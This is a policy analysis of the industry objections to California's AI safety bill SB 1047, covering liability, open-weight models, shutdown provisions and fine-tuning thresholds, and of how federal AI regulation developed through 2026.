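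An association's size also affects how much one member can influence its letters. CalChamber represents 13,000 companies, more than two-thirds of them with 100 or fewer employees, according to its *2024 Guide to the California Chamber of Commerce* (2024). Its board of 100 senior executives votes on policy after members' committees make recommendations. But the board meets four times a year and CalChamber tracks some 3,000 legislative proposals in that time, so staff and committees probably settle the wording of most letters. None of the seven officers and at-large executive committee members named in the guide worked for Google or Microsoft. BSA had 41 members in June 2024, which would have made it much easier for Microsoft to influence BSA's letters, though OpenAI and IBM were also members.

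Members sometimes publicly disagree with their trade associations, as Anthropic did with TechNet over SB 1047. Sustainable Views reports that Google and Microsoft supported California's climate disclosure rules while CalChamber opposed them.

Google opposed SB 1047 under its own name, as the associations did, but it did not necessarily share all of their reasons. Chamber of Progress dismissed fears of machines out of control, yet Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. The warnings about foreign rivals cannot safely be attributed to Google either, because CalMatters printed only one clause of Google's letter, and that clause contains no such warning.

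Microsoft's memberships make its neutrality look weaker. In the second half of August, when Hines was telling KQED that the company had no position, the U.S. Chamber was asking Newsom to veto the bill. Microsoft had paid the Chamber at least half a million dollars in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft's list attributes $283,500 of that to non-deductible expenses, a tax category that consists mainly of lobbying and political spending. The money was not earmarked for SB 1047, and there is no evidence that Microsoft asked for the Chamber's letter. But Microsoft gave up little by staying neutral, because associations it helped to fund made the case against the bill to legislators and the governor.

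BSA's position, "oppose unless amended", is the closest match to Microsoft's own because it fits a company that wanted changes and had not decided whether to fight the bill. BSA believed that governments had "a vital role" in setting guardrails, but warned that the bill might eliminate frontier development in California while models "continue to be developed elsewhere". It did not say whether it meant another state or another country. The changes it wanted were large. In April it had asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to focus on AI systems that decide who gets housing, jobs, credit or healthcare. That would have turned a bill about mass-casualty attacks into one chiefly about discrimination, so a BSA member could agree with its conditions and still want almost all of SB 1047 removed.

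## Whether the liability and open-source objections fit the bill

Liability for other people's misuse was one of the few objections in all four of the CalChamber coalition's letters. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, argued the point in more detail and tied it to open-weight models. Google's published complaint was about California's appeal to AI companies, and Microsoft said it preferred federal law, so the most detailed legal arguments against the bill come from other firms.

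In a June letter for Meta, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Rob Sherman objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing the bill envisaged. The two objections are stronger together. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, watch how people use them or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. If a court later asks whether the company did enough to prevent a disaster, and nobody has agreed what counts as enough, the safest course is to keep the weights private. According to The Markup, Meta predicted that developers would do this for fear of being held responsible for every use of their code. Sherman also wrote that Meta shared Wiener's aim of developing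 the most capable models safely, a mild concession of risk, since he did not mention what might go wrong.

The Andreessen Horowitz letter, dated 2 August, was a reply to Wiener from the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that software developers currently face limited liability in California, because contracts usually govern the use of software and courts then bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. SB 1047 would have added expensive duties, large penalties, and court orders to shut down or delete a model on which other businesses relied. Ramaswamy also warned that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and called this "the worst time" for new burdens. He was using the competitiveness framing eight weeks before the veto, but he represented an investor in AI startups, not Google or Microsoft.

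### What a developer would have answered for

Under the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would not have been liable merely because an outsider misused its model. The Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken a duty, for example by skipping the tests in its protocol or failing to take reasonable care over safeguards. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm that the developer's own conduct had not caused or materially enabled. According to *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same damage anyway.

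Sherman's complaint about missing standards fits the June text better than the final one. In June, the protocol had to identify specific tests that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Nobody knew which tests were sufficient, so a developer could work hard and still fall short. The final text required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, which a developer could meet with imperfect tests. Developers also had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but did not have to follow either.

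A court would still have had to decide what reasonable care meant in a field with few settled practices. House Science Committee Democrats, who had no product to defend, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and its benchmarks significantly underdeveloped. SIIA and CTA (2024) raised the same objection to the final text. The comparison with similar developers' protocols would have given a judge some guidance, but it would mainly have shown whether one company lagged behind a handful of others, all of which might have been too lax.

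One duty, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, was stricter than reasonable care because it did not mention how careful the developer had been. A court might have read the ban together with the reasonable care duties around it, but a developer that tested diligently and still misjudged the risk could not have counted on that.

The Attorney General's powers changed over the summer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June version, the state could seek injunctions, damages and shutdown orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The committee mentioned no such condition for civil penalties. The final text applied the condition to penalties but not to injunctions. The maximum penalties stayed at 10 and 30 percent, but in June these were percentages of the whole cost of developing a model, excluding labour.

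For cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft, the penalties for failing to check customers were small. They started at $50,000 for a first violation and could not exceed $10 million in total for related violations.

Some of the bill's defenders described these powers too narrowly. In his letter of 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs". But in both the June and the final text, an imminent threat was enough. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* says that fines required a violation that caused or materially enabled critical harm, but under the final text a much smaller harm, such as a single injury, would have been enough.

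Wiener's argument about existing negligence law was stronger, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee had also cited that law. It applied to models of any size and let any injured person sue, whereas only the Attorney General could have sued a developer for breaking SB 1047's safety duties. The contract rule that Ramaswamy cited matters little for most of the harms in the bill because it concerns purely financial losses. Victims of a chemical attack, for example, would have bodily injuries and no contract with the developer. The rule is more relevant to a cyberattack that costs businesses $500 million in lost trade.

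Ramaswamy was right that the bill added to negligence law, because the state could have sued before anyone was hurt and collected penalties on top of damages. He pointed out that even strict product liability, under which a company can be liable without having been careless, begins only when the company sells or distributes a product, whereas SB 1047's duties began before training. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought the industry was unused to the standards that apply to other products. "Liability is alien to tech," he told The Markup. Gandhi's view is fair as applied to the duty of reasonable care, but it does not answer the complaint about enforcement before harm.

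### The claim that developers could go to jail

Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The warning was based on a clause that made executives certify their company's compliance under penalty of perjury.

Wiener called the claim categorically false. He wrote that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, for example on a tax return or a driving licence application. A good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about what a model will do is not perjury. He added that harm caused by a model would not turn an honest statement into perjury.

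Ramaswamy accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, but argued more narrowly that fear of prosecution would make companies' risk statements less informative. Executives would have had to swear to the nature and magnitude of the harms their model might cause, and to the risk that their protocol would fail to prevent those harms. Such judgements are imprecise, so an executive who left out some remote danger might worry about prosecution, and lawyers would then advise companies to list every conceivable risk. He cited research on financial reporting that found analysts made worse decisions once disclosures passed a certain volume.

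This is a reasonable criticism of sworn risk assessments, but Y Combinator's claim was wrong even about the bill's June and July text. The August amendments then removed perjury from the bill.

### One open model and two fine-tunes

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing, at market prices, to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. One outsider spends $2 million fine-tuning the model, and another spends $12 million. Criminals then use each fine-tuned version to get precise instructions for an attack on a power grid, and each attack does $600 million of damage.

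The outsider who spent $2 million would have had no duties under the bill. The original company would have been liable for that version, but only if it had broken a duty of its own. If it had been careless with its safeguards, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million. If it had taken reasonable care and the release had posed no unreasonable risk, it would have owed nothing under SB 1047. Both the outsider and the criminals would still have been subject to ordinary civil and criminal law.

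The outsider who spent $12 million would have become the developer of a new covered model only if the fine-tuning had also used at least 3×10^25 operations. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, $12 million buys 1.2×10^25, so the original company would have stayed responsible. The outsider would have taken over the duties only if computing cost 40 cents or less per 10^18 operations. The $10 million minimum would therefore often not have determined who was responsible. At one dollar, a fine-tuner would have had to spend $30 million to become a developer, and the minimum would have mattered only at prices below about 33 cents.

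| Misused version | Who had the developer's duties | Largest penalty, first violation | Largest penalty, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million fine-tune | Original company | $15 million | $45 million |
| $12 million fine-tune, under 3×10^25 operations | Original company | $15 million | $45 million |
| $12 million fine-tune, at least 3×10^25 operations | The outsider | $1.2 million or $16.2 million | $3.6 million or $48.6 million |

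The last row has two figures because the penalty depended on the cost of the computing "used to train the covered model", and the bill did not settle whether that cost included the original training run for a fine-tuned model. The lower figures count only the fine-tuning. If a court had accepted that reading, an outsider who fine-tuned a $150 million model would have risked a much smaller penalty than the company that built it.

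For an attack on this scale, a developer might have owed more in damages than in penalties, because the Attorney General could have sought both and the bill set no maximum on damages. The original company could also have faced a claim in the third case. Its protocol had to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model and cause a critical harm. If the company had ignored that possibility, the state could have argued that this breach materially enabled the attack.

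The $2 million case also exposes what looks like a drafting mistake. The final text defined a fine-tuned "derivative" as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost that *exceeds* $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded the $2 million version. Lawmakers almost certainly meant to include it, because the June definition had no minimum cost and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative. A court could probably have held the original company liable anyway through its duties for the model it had released, but the company could have used the wording in its defense.

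Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the fine-tuning rules would bring startups under the bill. The claim had some merit for the July text, which set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. If the price of computing had fallen to 10 cents per 10^18 operations, a startup could have become the developer of a covered model by spending $3 million on fine-tuning. The August amendments prevented this.

The firm's other evidence was weaker. It counted three existing models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and predicted that the number of models under the bill would at least triple within a year. But the bill applied that threshold only to operations used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The firm also noted that many AI startups had raised more than $100 million, which is different from spending that much on computing for one model.

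### Why cheap fine-tuning was Meta's best evidence

The Assembly privacy committee supported SB 1047 and called its requirements "not onerous" in a June analysis. The analysis also contains the best evidence for the objection that the bill required too much of open-weight developers. Under the June text, the original developer remained responsible for its model after any fine-tuning that used less than 3×10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee took this to mean that the developer had to guarantee the model's safety under all such changes, and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

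The committee reasoned by comparing amounts of text, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. The original training run used about 65 million times as much text. A developer would have had to prepare for changes that almost anyone could afford to make, as well as for projects costing millions of dollars.

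The committee warned that the leaked figures might not be entirely reliable. A larger gap in the argument is that changing a model's behaviour differs from giving it a new dangerous ability. A few hundred pages of examples might well teach a model to stop refusing requests, but they are unlikely to teach it much new virology. A developer can therefore learn a lot before release by removing the safeguards itself and testing the model. The final text required something close to this, since the protocol had to describe how the tests assessed the risks of later modifications.

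The developer could not make its safeguards permanent once the weights were public. The final text of the bill supports Meta's objection on this point. The duty to protect a model against theft and tampering extended only to derivatives that the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them.

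The bill's effect on open-source releases would have depended on what the model could do. A developer could have published the weights after testing if the model had no dangerous abilities even without its safeguards. If the model could have given serious help with a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, the developer would probably have had to keep the weights private, while a competitor might have been able to sell access to an equally capable closed model. The bill therefore did not ban open-source releases, as Wiener said, but it would have been harder on companies that made them, as Meta said. Whether that was unfair depends on how likely such dangerous models were and whether there was any other way to keep them from attackers.

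### Shutdown, and which copies it covered

CalChamber and Andreessen Horowitz both objected to the requirement that developers be able to perform a "full shutdown", which critics called a kill switch. In the spring text, a full shutdown covered all copies and derivatives of a model on computers in the custody or control of the developer or of a company running a large computing cluster. The text made an exception for models released under certain licences, but CalChamber complained, with some justification, that the convoluted wording was hard to interpret.

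The Assembly privacy committee simplified the definition in June. It excluded derivatives outside the developer's control and explained that a company could build the shutdown into the hardware that ran a model instead of into the model itself. That largely answers Ramaswamy's warning in August that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they might a backdoor in encryption.

But the new definition still listed "a covered model" with no mention of control. Ramaswamy concluded that developers would have to be able to shut down covered models they did not control, and that Wiener's assurance to the contrary was inaccurate. That line supported his reading, but he overlooked the definition of a derivative, which included unmodified copies. A downloaded copy would therefore have fallen under the line that did mention control. The final text removed the doubt by changing the phrase to "a covered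 model controlled by a developer".

Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) went further in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* and argued that the shutdown requirement would help open models. He was answering members of Congress who had written that kill switches would "decimate" businesses built around open models. He compared the requirement to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers. He reasoned that a company that builds a product on a dangerous model can itself be sued, so it should prefer a model that someone can stop.

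This argument conflicts with another of Lessig's points, that the duty did not reach copies outside the developer's control. A business that downloaded Meta's Llama and ran it on its own machines would have had no circuit breaker from Meta. His reasoning works for models that developers run and rent out, as they usually do with closed models. If anything, the bill might have helped open models because their developers could not shut down copies that others held. Ramaswamy warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General obtained a shutdown order against its developer, but a startup with its own copy of the weights would have been much less exposed to that risk.

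Lessig had a better answer to Meta's fear of liability. Open-source developers have long used licences to disclaim responsibility for ordinary economic losses, and he thought this often made sense. But a licence does not bind an injured stranger, and he saw no reason to exempt software from the duty of reasonable care when the harm was mass casualties. On that view, Meta was asking for more protection than most industries have. Meta could reply that few manufacturers publish a product that anyone can rebuild and are then liable for some of the rebuilt versions.

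### Anthropic's case for liability after harm

Several of the bill's critics wanted the law to focus on the people who misuse AI. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, asked for legislation that "holds bad actors directly responsible". Ramaswamy noted that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Mozilla (2024) took a middle position, calling safe AI development a shared responsibility that the law should allocate proportionately.

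Anthropic (2024) agreed with the critics that the state should not dictate safety measures in advance, but it wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes. Its letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. The most important was to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether they followed it, but they could decide its contents. If shortcomings in the protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if the catastrophe was an attack by someone else.

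Anthropic contrasted this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would rightly not blame the laptop's maker, which has no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This is a direct answer to NetChoice, and it works best for models the developer still controls. Open-weight models are more like the laptop, because a user can remove the refusals.

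Anthropic's experience supported Meta's point about the lack of standards. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, yet the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic feared that state officials would choose the wrong measures and lock the industry into them. Its letter is better evidence of this problem than one from an opponent of the bill, because Anthropic wanted some version of the bill to pass.

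But liability after harm is limited by what a company can pay, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed the value of almost any developer. A firm close to bankruptcy would have little more to lose by risking one. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by keeping enforcement against imminent catastrophic threats.

Lawmakers adopted many of Anthropic's proposals, including removing the perjury provision and treating the protocol's quality as evidence of reasonable care, but they changed others. Anthropic wanted anyone fine-tuning a model to count as a developer once they spent $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For the $150 million model in the example above, the threshold would have been $15 million, so the original company would have been responsible for the $12 million version in every case. The final text used a flat $10 million along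 with the computing threshold.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own version. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies have a protocol and be truthful about it, and thought clearer liability would encourage them to make their protocols effective. Amodei described the burden on large developers as feasible because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar frameworks.

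Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about what the state could do before any harm occurred. He called the power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", and worried that auditors would have to judge compliance with the open-ended duty of reasonable care. The amendments had not addressed Anthropic's objections to the customer checks, the 72-hour reporting deadline or the breadth of the whistleblower provisions. He thought all of this was manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. He also partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition to it, because they had been slow to remove burdens that did little to prevent catastrophes.

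### Which objections survived August

The amendments also resolved some smaller complaints. Andreessen Horowitz had warned that competitors could obtain confidential safety reports through public records requests, and the final text exempted both the safety protocols and the audit reports from those requests. The firm had also complained that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence was vague, but this had never mattered much because no ordinary software would have met the computing and cost thresholds.

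Its argument about territory was more serious, and the amendments did not resolve it. Wiener, like Lovely, held that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. But the bill's definition of a developer did not mention California, and Ramaswamy argued that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so companies could avoid the bill by moving out of state. If he was right, Wiener's main answer to the location argument was much weaker than it seemed. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it placed a tremendous burden on commerce between states, but that claim is less convincing if companies in other states could easily ignore the bill.

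| Objection | Text of June and July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Wrong; perjury required a deliberate lie | Wrong; no perjury clause |
| The bill demands tests that do not exist | Largely right | Weaker; reasonable care was enough for testing, but benchmarks were scarce |
| Developers must be able to shut down downloaded copies | Arguable from one line of the definition | Wrong |
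| Small fine-tuners could become developers | Possible if computing became much cheaper | Wrong below $10 million |
| Original developers answer for other people's fine-tuning | Right, up to 3×10^25 operations | Right in many cases, but only if they broke a duty |
| The state can act before anyone is harmed | Right | Right for injunctions and imminent threats |

By September, a well-informed opponent could still have made only the last two objections to Newsom. Neither shows the bill was a mistake unless the danger was remote. NetChoice called the harms "entirely theoretical", and if they were, even a modest burden on open models was too much. Anthropic thought AI could enable serious misuse within one to three years, and it was willing to accept powers it disliked because it doubted Congress would act in time.

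## Whether the preference for federal rules was borne out

OpenAI weighed the same dangers as Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion and opposed the bill. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024, the day of Amodei's letter to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, while states could deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring (OpenAI, 2024). Microsoft had told reporters only that it preferred federal law, so Kwon's letter is a better source for the reasoning behind that preference, although he was not writing for Microsoft.

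### The case for leaving frontier models to Washington

Kwon argued that the harms the bill addressed, such as those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are national security matters, and that the people who understand them mostly work for the federal government, in the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies. He feared that if states enforced rules on such weapons, they would compete with federal agencies for a small number of specialists and weaken everyone's teams. He added that policy on open-weight models affects export controls and investment rules, which states do not run, and that the federal government had already joined international agreements on AI safety. He also argued that a single federal framework would avoid a "patchwork" of state laws, give developers "clarity and certainty", and help the country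 keep its advantage over "countries like China".

The point about weapons is the hardest to rebut, because a tester may need classified knowledge to judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and a state attorney general has no routine access to such knowledge. But California's officials would have needed less expertise than Kwon implied, because SB 1047 would have required developers to test their own models and consider guidance from NIST, a federal body. Federal law would also have taken precedence over the bill's requirements. Expertise would have become a problem if the Attorney General had sued and a California judge had needed to decide how dangerous a model was.

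Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). He repeated his doubt that Congress would act, and pointed out that Californians would have no data privacy law if the state had waited for a federal one. On security, he cited endorsements from John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. He claimed that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That was a slight exaggeration, because Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing rules about weapons, though he did not call any of the developer's duties unworkable.

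While OpenAI was asking California to leave regulation to the federal government, Kwon named three bills in Congress that the company supported. By his description, one would have given congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. None of the bills, as described, would have regulated developers, for example by requiring them to test models or hold back dangerous ones. A stronger institute might have produced the standards that a later law needed, but Congress never passed that bill.

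### Lofgren's different objection

Kwon cited Representative Zoe Lofgren in support, but she had not asked Wiener to leave the subject to Congress. Lofgren, a Californian who led the House Science Committee Democrats, wrote to him on 7 August and asked the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study". She said the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and there was little evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. She wanted lawmakers to concentrate on demonstrated problems such as discrimination and misinformation.

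Those objections would apply equally to a federal law with the same duties. In his letter, Kwon considered the weapons risks serious enough for the National Security Council, whereas Lofgren called the risks behind the bill hypothetical. The only federal policy she relied on was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 recommendation to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them.

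Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had not passed major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He added that it had debated data privacy and net neutrality for years without passing a law on either. Lofgren had not proposed waiting for Congress, so this part of the letter was a better answer to Kwon, who proposed it ten days later.

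Wiener responded to the concern that the science was immature by noting that NIST had just published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. He also argued that legislators who wait for completely clear standards will never legislate. The largest developers had already promised the White House and governments meeting in Seoul that they would run safety tests, but he thought the public should not have to depend on promises nobody could enforce.

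Both sides had therefore made predictions. Kwon expected federal policy to bring clarity, and Wiener expected Congress to do nothing.

### What the federal government had in 2024

There was little binding federal law when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied mainly to government agencies, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy. It mainly required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure SB 1047 also used, and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not require them to pass those tests. The AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, could examine a model only if the developer agreed.

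The other measures were voluntary. Google and Microsoft both joined the White House commitments of July 2023 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which covered safety testing but carried no penalty for noncompliance.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, five months after the Chamber's letter. This ended the reporting duty, but the companies' voluntary commitments remained. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July, and Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes it as a roadmap for keeping US global leadership in AI.

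Opponents of SB 1047 could not have known who would win the November 2024 election. But they knew that a new president could revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, and the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to do so. A state law would have outlasted the change of administration unless Congress or the courts had removed it. In this respect, the objection that California was duplicating federal work failed quickly.

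### An attempt to bar state laws

The main federal proposal on state AI laws in 2025 was a ten-year moratorium, which Republicans in Congress put into a budget bill with no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Google seems to have supported the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the Consumer Technology Association, but not Microsoft. The list's title does not name a measure, but the list dates from the last days of June 2025, just before the vote, so it almost certainly concerns the moratorium.

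Another Senate Commerce Committee list, *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, includes Microsoft, Meta, TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, but not Google. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, proposed the framework in September 2025 along with the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from existing federal rules. A politician's list of supporters is weaker evidence than a company's own letter, since a company may agree with only part of a package. Still, each company was on record as backing a federal measure that would have reduced the number of rules AI companies faced.

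The White House then tried to do some of what Congress had refused to do. In November, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) opposed both a moratorium and a proposed order to preempt state laws, arguing that a state law could later be brought into line with a national standard. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

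The complaint about a patchwork of state laws had meanwhile become stronger. CCIA, a trade association that had opposed SB 1047, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. But those bills covered every use of AI, from chatbots to hiring software, so the count shows little about how many states were regulating the training of frontier models, the subject of SB 1047.

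CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so little of the "saving" would come from lower government spending on compliance with state laws.

### Federal power without a federal law

By mid-2026 the administration had returned to the idea of examining models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked developers to give federal agencies access to advanced models a month before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than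 two weeks earlier. PPC Land attributes the delay to pushback from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The reviews were voluntary, according to ArcaMax, but the industry had still wanted them to be shorter. These reports concern the industry in general, not Google or Microsoft specifically.

The administration also used powers that companies could not decline. *Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) describes two cases from that summer. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to withdraw Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, citing a cybersecurity risk. Some weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of GPT-5.6 and to limit early access to government-vetted partners. The government had relaxed both restrictions by 9 July.

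These cases partly support Kwon. California could not have withdrawn a model from the whole world, and a federal agency did it quickly. That reach matters a great deal if a model does threaten national security. But Kwon had also promised that federal policy would give AI companies clarity and certainty, and OpenAI was among the companies that had to change their plans without a published rule to consult.

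Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this criticism himself. He called the situation "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan under it. He thought the federal government had been right to act on the concern about Fable 5 but had used the wrong tool.

In October, Smith, Microsoft's president, went further and called for global AI regulation that would include an emergency brake and incident reports, saying that AI faced fewer safety rules than milk or washing machines (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). Both measures closely resembled protections in SB 1047, on which Microsoft had taken no position two years earlier. But the company did not favor strict rules across the board. In July it had joined Nvidia, Meta and other technology companies in urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models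 broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*).

### Google signed in Washington and Microsoft in Paris

On 29 September 2026, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the safety of frontier models. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, alongside leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign. The companies agreed to keep strong internal controls on their models, give a dedicated team responsibility for them, appoint an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Deutscher pointed out that several of the companies already did some of this.

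The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had accepted some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is softer, as the White House said the companies "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January (quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

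SB 1047 would have required annual audits from 1 January 2026, almost exactly a year before the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. Google has accepted in principle a practice that the bill it opposed would have made compulsory, but the accord's pledges are voluntary, so Google can still withdraw without breaking the law.

Microsoft's absence does not necessarily mean that it objected. The accord is for companies that develop frontier models, and Reuters that month named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies with the most advanced American models. But this cannot fully explain Microsoft's absence, because Nvidia, which is known mainly for its chips, signed.

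Six weeks later, the two companies' positions were reversed. Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, and Google did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies joined, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the United States government did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or agreed limits on risk. The Paris Call therefore gave Google and Microsoft no more binding duties than the accord did. The companies differed over whose voluntary agreement to join, and the available evidence is too weak to infer a difference of principle.

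### The bills before Congress

Wiener's forecast about Congress has held up so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September 2026 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By early December, more than two years after Kwon's letter, Congress had still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, though it had begun to consider serious proposals.

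In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. On 23 July they followed it with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would have applied to developers that trained models using more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have had to undergo continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations, according to the summary on BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The Secretary of Commerce could have suspended the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but states would have kept their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

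The bill was close to what Kwon had asked for in 2024. A federal department would have dealt with catastrophic risk under one set of rules. A co-sponsor, Scott Peters, praised those rules in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". In one respect the bill was stricter than SB 1047, under which California's Attorney General would have needed a court order to stop a release.

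Google's and Microsoft's positions on the FRONTIER Act are unclear. Trade associations were cautious. TechNet welcomed the idea of a federal framework for national security risks and called the June draft, which had wider preemption, a constructive starting point. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill, but it may have stayed silent for reasons other than caution, or Trahan's office may not have asked it for comment.

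Senators were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a September Reuters report on talks between Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state laws. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

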